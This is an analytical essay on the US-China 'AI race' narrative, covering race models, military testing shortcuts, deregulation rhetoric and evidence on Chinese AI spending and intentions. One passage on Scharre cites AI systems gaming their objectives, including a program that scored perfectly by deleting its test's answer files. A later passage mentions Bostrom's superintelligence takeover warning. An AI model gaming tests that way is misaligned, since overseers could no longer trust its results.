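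In 2021, Scharre presented the speed race as a possibility. Whitney told reporters that drones and the defences against them now evolve within weeks, but that describes how quickly engineers change their designs, not machines making decisions too quickly for people. The case for a speed race may be stronger in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, according to the summary of Scharre's interview with Rodriguez. In that interview, Scharre called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition," in which what matters is whose military organisation can learn to use the technology. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of national economies.

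### Does the name matter?

One could object that the choice of label matters little, because a commander whose forces face a faster machine is in the same danger whether scholars call the situation an arms race, a security dilemma or a competition to adopt AI. Kania and Scharre give this objection some support, since both reject the "arms race" label but say the risks of military competition in AI are real.

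The reply is right about the size of the danger, but the choice of name affects which remedies make sense. Governments that believe they are in an arms race can try to limit budgets or numbers of weapons, as they did with battleships and nuclear missiles. Those limits would do little about a race in speed, because a state could automate its decisions without buying more weapons. In a technology race, governments need engineers and research money, and a treaty might not help at all.

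Because Kania focused on risk rather than numbers, she proposed that the major militaries commit to fail-safes or circuit breakers for AI systems. She cited a precedent from the Cold War, when American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States later shared the technology openly because it was safer if other countries' weapons had locks too. Kania was less hopeful about formal agreements, because United Nations talks on cyber security had reached a consensus on principles and then collapsed when the great powers' interests diverged.

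## The case that talk of a race was itself a danger

Kania and Scharre objected to "arms race" partly because the phrase leads governments towards the wrong remedies. Other critics worry that if governments and companies take more risks when they think they are racing, talk of a race can make AI more dangerous even where there is no race.

### Talking about a race and running one

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), made this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper dated 15 November 2017, two weeks after Eric Schmidt's talk at CNAS. They assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Their two examples of what might follow were people cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

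Talk of a race can do harm even when there is no race. If analysts in Washington say China is racing when it is not, American officials might drop a safety rule or turn down an invitation to talks. If Chinese officials then respond to the American speeches, a real race may begin, giving both sides reasons to hurry that neither had before.

A separate danger is that one company or government might win and hold power that nobody else could check, even if every developer had been careful. Putin was referring to this when he called a monopoly "strongly undesirable." Advocates of racing also fear this outcome, but usually only if the other side wins.

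Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced its goals. This makes their argument harder to test, because the talk and the rivalry were growing at the same time. They also asked what AI researchers could do about the risks, and how to describe the rush to build powerful AI in a way that would encourage collaboration.

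*Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article that draws on Asian American studies, argues that rhetoric about an AI arms race between the United States and China is deeply racialised, and that earlier critics gave this little attention. If that is right, the rhetoric may harm people of Chinese descent even if no country races or changes its AI policy.

### Scharre's "Killer Apps"

In *Killer Apps*, Paul Scharre of CNAS applied the argument to governments and their militaries. He wrote that the real danger for each country came from "the perception of a race" leading everyone to deploy unsafe systems too early, not from falling behind in AI. Countries trying to win would endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

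His argument needs two claims, that AI systems are unreliable and that competition leads people to test them less. He had plenty of evidence for the first. Cars with advanced autopilot features had driven without warning into trucks, concrete barriers and parked cars. A group of 52 researchers had collected dozens of cases in which AI systems found unexpected ways to reach their goals. One program meant to learn to walk in a simulation moved fastest by repeatedly falling over. Another got a perfect score by deleting the files that held the answers to its test.

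Military systems also have to work while an enemy is trying to make them fail. Researchers had stuck a few small black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network mistook it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Scharre wrote that programmers can often patch an ordinary software flaw once they find it, but that nobody knew how to protect AI systems completely against such tricks.

To show how competition cuts testing, he imagined a government that has built an AI system able to break into its adversaries' networks undetected. The first country to use such a system would gain a huge advantage. The government worries that an adversary is building one too, so it stops testing early and deploys its own. This can happen even if the adversary has no such system, because the government is acting on what it believes.

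For this reason Scharre asked officials to tone down their rhetoric, which he thought "could easily become self-fulfilling." He singled out Michael Griffin, who complained in 2018 that America was not yet in the race and showed no concern about the risks, or even awareness of them. Scharre also wanted more public money for safety research, teams of testers who would attack American systems before an enemy did, and talks with China and Russia about uses of AI that might cause escalation or loss of control.

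He wrote that there was no need to fear a robot uprising, and that the real threat would come from humans. Even readers who think AI will never act against its operators can accept his argument, because it depends only on software failing in surprising ways and people being in a hurry.

Scharre's CNAS essay gives no case in which race talk led a government to deploy an unsafe AI system. His nearest example was self-driving cars, where companies were competing for customers. In 2019 militaries had fielded few systems of the kind he feared, so the lack of a case is only weak evidence against his argument.

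### Why a careful team might gamble

One might expect rivals to be careful anyway, since a disaster would hurt them too. Armstrong and colleagues had already built a small mathematical model in which they are not. Its rules are simple:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
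- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In the model, a team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

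Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*. The rival will therefore cut its own precautions and overtake whenever *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently, whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, and never more than 1.

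Suppose the lead is 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, it can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

The leader can't simply be more careful, because its rival would then gain by cutting corners. Suppose that at an enmity of 0.5 the leader tried a safety level of 0.8. Its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4. The leader would then have to cut its own precautions or lose.

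The size of the lead is random in the model, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk. If *n* teams all know each other's capabilities and µ is no greater than *e*, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, that is two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. The table applies this and their other formulas to two teams with µ = 1. At that value, the gap between the least and most capable team possible matters as much as the gap between no precautions and complete safety.

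| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. This is uncomfortable for people who publish comparisons of Chinese and American talent, papers and chips, but it does not show that secrecy is best. When enmity is 0.5, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

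### Where the talk comes in

Armstrong and colleagues call enmity "something that we can work on," and suggest reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They never mention rhetoric, so the claim that race talk raises enmity (*e*) is an inference, though a natural one. Someone who believes that the winner will rule the world has good reason to think a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster.

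Talk of a race might also change how large people think the lead is. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead. At an enmity of 1 it would choose a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 70 to 90 percent. The model does not include such mistakes, but governments do make them. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), key American experts in the late 1950s were convinced that they were in "a desperate race" with the Soviet Union and that the Soviets led in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" did not exist, and the United States was ahead.

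The model gives the consequences of a certain level of enmity, *e*, but nobody has measured *e* for Washington or Beijing, or shown that speeches change it. Some enmity may also be justified. Schmidt feared that Chinese leadership in AI would spread "high-tech authoritarianism," and if he was right, less hostile language would not make that outcome any better.

The model also has only one prize, which goes to the first team to finish. Most military AI is not like that, since an army that adopts drones a year late still gets drones. The model fits better if AI can speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes permanent. But that is the reason advocates of racing give for hurrying, so the model's warning is most relevant when their case is strongest.

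### The V-22's missing tests

The model assumes that people in a hurry give up safety. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gave a real example, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly like a plane. In April 2000, a V-22 crashed at Marana, Arizona, killing 19 US service members. It had entered a "vortex ring state," in which a rotor descends into its own turbulent air and loses lift. The V-22 has two rotors side by side, so if only one loses lift, the pilots can lose control.

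Scharre wrote that the programme had flown only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gave a slightly different account in *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defense secretary. It described 103 test conditions for the aircraft's flying qualities, including tests for vortex ring state. To get back on budget and schedule, the programme cut the 103 to 49 and then flew 33 of those. The 16 it planned but never flew were at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots with heavy loads. Testers therefore skipped about two-thirds of the original conditions, but the letter does not show how many of the skipped ones concerned this hazard.

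The auditors blamed managers' incentive to postpone difficult tests, since a failure could make a weapons programme look less attractive and expose it to funding cuts. Scharre quotes the V-22's programme manager as saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

The manufacturers disputed the auditors' findings. Lewis reported in Flight International that investigators had attributed the crash to pilot error, because the aircraft was descending far faster than the flight manual allowed. Programme officials pointed out that every development schedule changes as data come in, and one source denied that the V-22 was any more prone to vortex ring state than other aircraft. This is a reasonable defence, since the manual did contain a limit and the pilots exceeded it. But GAO quoted the military's own crash investigators, who were concerned that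 it had been so "easy" to lose control and thought the consequences of exceeding the limit were too grave. More tests might have made the danger clearer to the crews, but nobody can show that they would have prevented the crash.

The programme was hurrying to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a foreign rival. The case therefore supports the claim that time pressure leads a military to test less, even on hardware that can kill its own people. It doesn't show that fear of China would have the same effect, but that seems plausible, because the race narrative includes dates, and an official who believes that China will lead by 2030 also has a deadline.

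Scharre gives other reasons to doubt that military caution would prevent such shortcuts. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, almost 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. He considers this normal for an organisation that accepts risk in training and testing. Slow programmes can take shortcuts too. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI systems were safe.

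He also sees pressures in the other direction, since commanders want weapons that work and want to keep control of their forces. He thinks militaries might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily if they were not competing. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who wrote in 2018 that the riskiest periods come right after AI makes a new capability possible. A government that thinks it is racing has the most reason to use a system at that point, when testers know least about it.

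### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Governments do much of their weapons testing out of public view but argue about regulation in the open, so it is easier to find people using the race as a reason for fewer safeguards. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects many examples and calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether the sacrifice delivers what its supporters promise, without addressing whether the race is real.

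Most of his American examples come from the first half of 2025. In February Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry." In March OpenAI advised the government on its coming AI plan and warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," the date the State Council had set in 2017. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it.

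The administration's "Winning the AI Race" plan followed that July. Foreign Affairs describes its premise as the belief that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money, a milder version of what the House had wanted. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so it did not treat all safety work as a handicap.

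The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found that people cited the race with China as a reason to resist rules on competition and data privacy and to ask for more state support for AI. It thinks an occasional talking point has become an institutional position that government, the military and industry promote together.

A Lawfare article argues that talk of a race can shut down the comparison of costs and benefits that regulators normally make. If a safety test would delay a new model by a month and prevent one serious accident a year, people could debate whether it was worth the delay. That debate becomes impossible if every month of delay might lose the race. The article accepts that American superiority in AI can be beneficial "on the margin," but objects to treating that margin as a reason to abandon the comparison.

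Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that racing without them makes a country more secure. His evidence against the first is the most concrete. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up a permanent safeguard may gain only a few months' lead. He is less convincing on the second, because much of the research on whether rules help or hurt innovation concerns environmental regulation, and AI companies may respond differently. Against the third, he argues that deregulation makes it easier for others to use AI in cyber attacks or to build biological weapons, and harder for anyone to keep very advanced AI under control.

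The race model complicates his point about short leads. In that model, the leader's safety can be at most its lead divided by enmity, so a shrinking lead means fewer precautions. Cutting safeguards may gain a country almost nothing that lasts, but its leaders may feel more pressure to do it as the gap closes.

Race talk has also helped create regulation. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Transformer, a WIRED report traced the key work on these controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The controls also stop American companies from selling some of their best products to Chinese customers. People who believe in the race seem to oppose rules that slow American developers and support rules that slow Chinese ones.

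In September 2026, while leading AI executives were urging caution, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The remarks show that he was reluctant to slow down, but his reason is less clear because neither phrase mentions China.

### Would quieter language help?

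One reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Michael Brown (2023), a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told a House committee that China aimed to displace the United States as the leading technological and economic superpower. He urged Congress to shape "the competition already underway" and set the conditions to win it. If he was right about China's aims, softer American language would not change them. Michael Horowitz gave a reason that doesn't depend on either country's intentions. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that AI was spreading to many countries, which would give more governments a stake in regulating it but also more incentive to go it alone.

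Scharre accepts that the competition is real and compares AI with space and nuclear weapons, where a government can admit the dangers of competing without disarming. He advises countries to change how they compete, by testing their own systems properly and encouraging others to do the same. In the race model, any fall in enmity lowers the risk, so toning down the rhetoric could help a little even if most of the enmity has other causes.

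People can race towards something that is not worth reaching first, although Grace accepts that denying the race can sound absurd, like pointing at chess champions in the middle of an aggressive game and saying that this isn't a tournament. If people are going fast because they have misjudged the prize, what they hear about it matters a good deal.

Another reply is that race talk has not stopped American states from regulating. The Senate removed the ten-year ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. California passed a law on the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is good evidence that the race argument can fail even when its supporters make it openly and a president agrees with them, but it does not show that the argument had no effect.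 Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which slows them far less than a compulsory test before release would. Legislators might have asked for more without the race talk, or they might have written the same laws.

The most difficult objection for Scharre and Abiri is that talk of a race may not be what causes deregulation. Technology companies resisted regulation long before anyone mentioned a race with China, and the Trump administration wanted to deregulate many industries that have no Chinese rival to fear. Abiri himself writes that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests, giving companies freedom from oversight and politicians a simple story. If so, the race may be their public justification for something they wanted anyway, and they would find another if it went out of fashion. Even the House vote is poor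 evidence that the race argument persuaded members, because the ban was one provision in an enormous budget bill.

Showing that talk of a race changed conduct would take something like a record of officials shortening a test because they had come to believe that China was close behind. A comparison of similar technologies with and without a supposed foreign rival would also help. The evidence here includes neither. The V-22 case links haste to missing tests, but it involved no race talk. Abiri's examples link race talk to arguments against regulation, without showing that anyone changed their mind. The two fit together well, but the connection between them is still an inference.

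Experts also disagree about how much of the danger comes from racing. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debated whether the greatest risks come from the rapid, competitive race or from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments may not know how close anyone is to building it.

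Giving up the language of racing would also have a drawback, because officials use it to get a slow bureaucracy to move. Scharre calls their reluctance to describe AI as immature quite understandable. But Chinese officers could also read what Will Roper wrote in his 2020 article, that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Scharre suggests that a government can offset such messages by spending visibly on testing and safety research, which rivals are more likely to believe than a speech because it costs money.

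## Whether China was racing the United States

Talk of an AI race can start one only if at least one of the two countries is not already racing. In a race, two sides each try to reach the same goal before the other. A country can spend heavily on AI and say it wants to lead the world without racing anyone. To show that China was racing, one would need evidence that its leaders had the same goal as the Americans and were hurrying because of them.

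China could be racing for AI in every industry, stronger armed forces, or superintelligence, and it could pursue one of these and ignore the rest. Lawfare also objects that AI has no finish line, but competition between two shops has no finish line either, and each shop may still hurry because of the other.

Evidence that the Chinese government was hurrying is hard to find because it makes policy in private. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive versions of its rules, while in Washington they can read congressional hearings.

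### Ding's index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, Ding set out to correct four beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the State Council's 2017 plan, that Beijing directed everything from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed the safety and ethics of AI.

The belief that the central government directed China's AI effort matters because a country can race only if it acts as one competitor. Ding found that ministries, city governments, companies and laboratories were pursuing their own interests. The companies also had foreign investors. Naspers, a South African firm, owned a third of Tencent, and American investors made 20 deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, up from five the year before.

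Ding built the AI Potential Index to test whether China was winning. He chose four drivers of AI progress, estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver, and averaged the shares. Where he had several measures of a driver, he averaged those first.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, and funding for makers of one kind of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
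| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts, and presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, investment in them, and start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data, and some people thought that data mattered most. Qi Lu, chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that data would put China in the best position to exploit AI. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other driver for China to draw level with the United States, but his figures imply a higher threshold. If the other drivers each have a weight of 1 and data has a weight of *w*, China's total is 20*w* + 48.5 and America's is 5.5*w* + 124.6, which are equal when *w* is about 5.2.

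The index may also have understated how quickly China was catching up. China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups rose from about 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but Ding averaged the 2017 figure with investment from 2012 to 2016, when China's share was under 7 percent. Using only the 2017 figure would give China a score of about 20 and the United States about 32, still a wide gap.

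In the interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ding called the index "a very rough first shot approximation." His colleagues had debated whether to release it. He no longer thought the number of phone users was a good measure of data.

The index is good evidence that China was not ahead in 2018, mainly because the gap in chips was large. It cannot show whether China was racing, because the country in second place may be trying hardest. Ding found that Chinese officials paid special attention to American AI strategy. He thought this could mean that they saw AI partly as a contest between the two countries, or that the United States could influence what China did.

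He told his interviewer that Chinese strategists had thought they were behind because the Obama administration published three white papers on AI in 2016. Many Western observers in turn read China's 2017 plan as a sign that the West had to catch up.

### What Chinese officials told Allen

Chinese officials were worried about an arms race too, Gregory Allen reported for CNAS in February 2019 after four trips to China. Fu Ying, a senior Chinese legislator and former ambassador to Britain, had said in July 2018 that countries should cooperate "to preemptively prevent the threat of AI." One official told Allen that AI would make states more willing to attack each other because they would lose fewer soldiers. Others feared that armed forces using AI without agreed norms would misread one another and escalate a conflict by accident.

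They attributed the risk of accidental war to the use of AI weapons, which could happen without a race. But in September 2018 a Chinese government think tank also urged Beijing to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries." Its white paper summarized the Belfer Center report that Allen had co-written a year earlier, so Chinese officials were reading the same American literature as officials in Washington.

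Allen also found that most Chinese leaders thought the military use of AI was inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, said in October 2018 that on future battlefields "there will be no people fighting," and he expected lethal autonomous weapons to be common by 2025. In April 2018 China had told the United Nations that it supported a ban on such weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless.

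Allen considered that definition the strongest sign that the Chinese government might be insincere, but he did not think the arms programmes proved its insincerity. States have often condemned arms races while taking part in them.

Both kinds of evidence have limits. Officials who meet an American researcher at a conference have reason to sound cooperative, and Allen noted that Fu Ying often presented China's position to American think tanks. A weapons executive has reason to predict a large market for weapons. The officials' fears and ambitions could still both be real, and together they would fit a security dilemma better than a plan to win a race.

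### Billions or tens of billions

Allen wrote that China's national and local governments did not disclose their AI spending but that the total was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars." At least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or almost $15 billion.

Ten months later, Acharya and Arnold (2019) gave a much lower estimate in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for CSET. They estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, and thought it highly unlikely that the government was spending tens of billions a year.

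They began with the finance ministry's figure of 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) for civilian research and development, and then estimated how much of it went to AI. For basic research they used the grants of China's main science foundation, of which 1 to 3 percent went to AI. For applied work they read the government's calls for proposals, in which 22 of 594 projects were about AI on a strict reading and 85 on a generous one. From this they estimated that AI received 3 to 10 percent of the money for applied work.

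The military estimate required more guesswork. The ministry leaves about $45 billion of its science and technology spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that up to all of it was military, that 60 percent of the military portion went to research, and that 1 to 10 percent of that research concerned AI. They estimated total civilian and military spending on AI research at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, with "very low certainty."

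The two estimates measure different things. Allen meant everything the state spent on carrying out its AI plans, while Acharya and Arnold counted only research and development in one year. They separately estimated that guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy shares in companies, put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, on generous assumptions. Adding the top of both ranges gives about $16 billion, so "tens of billions" is plausible for several years of spending but probably too high for one.

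Large announcements are also a poor guide to spending. By late 2018 China's guidance funds had raised at most a third of the money they had announced, and most planned to spend it over as long as ten years. If the two regional commitments that Allen mentioned followed that pattern, together they would have supplied about $1 billion a year.

Americans often quoted a higher figure. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that "total spending" on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not explain how she got these figures or say that the money was public or for research. Acharya and Arnold found a commentary in The Hill that set her $70 billion beside the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020, as though the two were comparable. Their own estimate for China was of the same order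 as the US government's planned spending.

How China divided its 2018 spending is more informative than the total, which even if exact would not show whether China was speeding up because of the United States. At most $290 million of the civilian money went to basic research, and the rest went to applications and development. That fits a government that wanted to put AI to use more than one trying to be first to a breakthrough, though companies were already doing the most advanced research.

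### The economic competition

Ding thought economic benefit was "the primary, immediate driving force" behind Chinese AI. The consultancy PwC had estimated that AI could make China's economy 26 percent larger, the biggest gain of any country. The McKinsey Global Institute thought machines could do 51 percent of work activities in China, the highest share anywhere. Such automation would help a country with an ageing workforce. China would have had these reasons to adopt AI even if the United States had no AI industry.

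The United States did cause China to hurry in one industry, computer chips. After American export restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE in 2018, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China had to learn from the "disaster" and build its own core technologies. The government had wanted for years to depend less on foreign suppliers, but Allen reported that the restrictions made the goal more urgent. A second national chip fund, reportedly worth $44.5 billion, followed one that had invested $20.5 billion from 2014.

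More recent evidence also suggests that the state has broad economic aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment. Given the record of the guidance funds, it is uncertain how much of that money will arrive.

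"Technology race" is a fair name for this competition, as long as it does not imply that the second country to adopt AI gets nothing. Ding pointed out that China and the United States may mean different things by "winning".

### The military competition

The case that China was racing is strongest for military AI, because an army's strength matters only relative to its rivals'. In October 2018 a major general at China's Central Military Commission said the goal was to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers."

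Chinese planners hoped AI would let them skip a stage of development. CNAS reported that they were investing in cheap, long-range uncrewed submarines, which could threaten American aircraft carriers for a fraction of what a similar fleet would cost. A Chinese scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on maintaining its old systems and too little on new ones.

China's early spending was modest. In 2018, Ding found only limited material evidence that China was militarising AI, and much of the Chinese academic writing on the subject was speculative and concerned American research projects. Early that year, a Chinese military university set up two centres for AI and unmanned systems, which soon had a combined research staff of more than 200. Allen described them as one of the largest government AI research organisations in the world, but DeepMind alone had about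 700 employees.

By 2021, CSET researchers had examined more than 18,300 public contracts awarded by the Chinese army and concluded that it might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, according to the South China Morning Post. This is the most direct evidence of Chinese military procurement, and it counts against the view that the contest was entirely an American invention. But such a study would miss secret contracts, and its result depends heavily on which purchases count as AI.

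Equal spending also does not show an arms race in the strict sense, because spending can be equal without growing. The evidence does show that the two armed forces studied each other and cited each other's programmes as reasons for their own. This supports Scharre's view that the competition is a security dilemma.

### A race to superintelligence?

Some Americans have proposed a race to superintelligence, or to the artificial general intelligence that might come before it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In September 2026 President Trump was quoted as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They looked for similar behaviour in China and did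 not find it.

They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and wrote that China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They also did not think Washington had raced consistently, because it had allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

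The behaviour of Chinese companies supports those who doubt that China was racing the United States. The Lowy Institute notes that Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that American technology companies are among the users. A government that thought these systems would soon decide who ruled the world would probably not let companies give them away.

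*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger claim, that the narrative of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." According to the quoted passage, the strongest versions of the narrative come almost entirely from the West, and the real race to artificial general intelligence is between mostly American companies.

This argument is convincing about superintelligence but too strong as an account of 2018. That year, scholars at Tsinghua University described AI as a race between China and the United States, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. American writers exaggerated the rivalry, but Chinese leaders had described it too.

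The passage also says that many promoters of the narrative stand to profit from it. Transformer describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and hearings. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the narrative in an essay against AI safety regulation and feared that China would achieve "global dominance" in AI. Like the commissioners' business ties, these financial interests are a reason to check the claim but do not make it false.

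This case also calls for caution. Much of it rests on one scholar, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their main quotation. The lack of public evidence is also less reassuring because China makes policy in private. Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues did not see. They also cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

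China's position could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

### Schmidt's forecast and the gap in 2026

Eric Schmidt forecast that China would catch up with the United States by about 2022 and later, writing with Graham Allison, that China would overtake the United States after about 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) says that the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three.

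By that measure, Schmidt was right that China would catch up fast, but he expected it too early, and China had still not passed the United States. Abiri's figures for 2024 and early 2025 also showed the gap closing. The gap narrowed while Washington was tightening controls on chip exports, which suggests that the controls did not preserve the US lead, although it might have shrunk even faster without them.

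Measuring the gap in months can be misleading, because a short lead matters more when AI is improving faster. It also doesn't measure how widely each country uses its models, which was Ding's main concern.

A small gap also does not prove that China is racing, because a country that copies well can stay close behind the leader without trying to overtake it. Ding reported in 2018 that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world. The Lowy Institute expects that if American companies build superintelligence, Chinese companies will probably be able to do so soon afterwards. Asia Society points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

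The largest remaining American advantage is in computing. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, so the gap between their models could widen again if progress comes to depend more on the number of chips.

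## Why race framing left little place for risks shared by all developers

American and Chinese developers build similar AI systems by similar methods. If their best models are only two or three months apart, a flaw that makes one country's systems unsafe will probably turn up in the other's too, whoever is ahead. Such a flaw would be dangerous even if China had never been racing.

Security analysts in Washington wrote much more about losing to China than about dangers that both countries face. The race frame helps explain this, because a writer who describes AI as a contest has to say who is ahead and can ignore other questions. But analysts also neglected shared risks for other reasons, some of them unrelated to China.

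### Only the gap counts

A country's position in a race is relative, so an analyst who tracks only the lead would miss harm that falls equally on every country. If an AI accident cut off the electricity in both the United States and China for a week, millions of people would suffer, but the American lead, whether in months, patents or computing power, would be the same as before.

Michael Horowitz's 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives little attention to the largest shared risk. Early on, it mentions Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent AI might take over the world and even eliminate humans "as an inadvertent consequence of its programming." The article returns to artificial general intelligence only near the end, where Horowitz says it would matter to the competition "only if there is a clear reward to being first."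 He thought it unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead to lock in its lead. This is a reasonable answer to the question of who would win, but Bostrom's question was whether the winner could control what it had built, and an article about the balance of power did not have to answer that.

In *Killer Apps*, Scharre accepted that a government that fears another country will win the AI race might reasonably double its own investment. But he wrote that AI endangers the race's winners as well as its losers.

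### What "risk" came to mean

Horowitz also specified the kind of risk he meant, writing that the risk for the United States "in terms of balance of power" lay in "taking its military superiority for granted." Many officials were less careful, and Will Roper's remark that "not having" AI is worse than fearing it has no such qualification.

The public summary of the Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy listed "the costs of not implementing this strategy" as outdated weapons, weaker ties between allies, less access to foreign markets, and growing trouble for free societies. It gave no matching list of what might happen if the department adopted AI and the AI failed.

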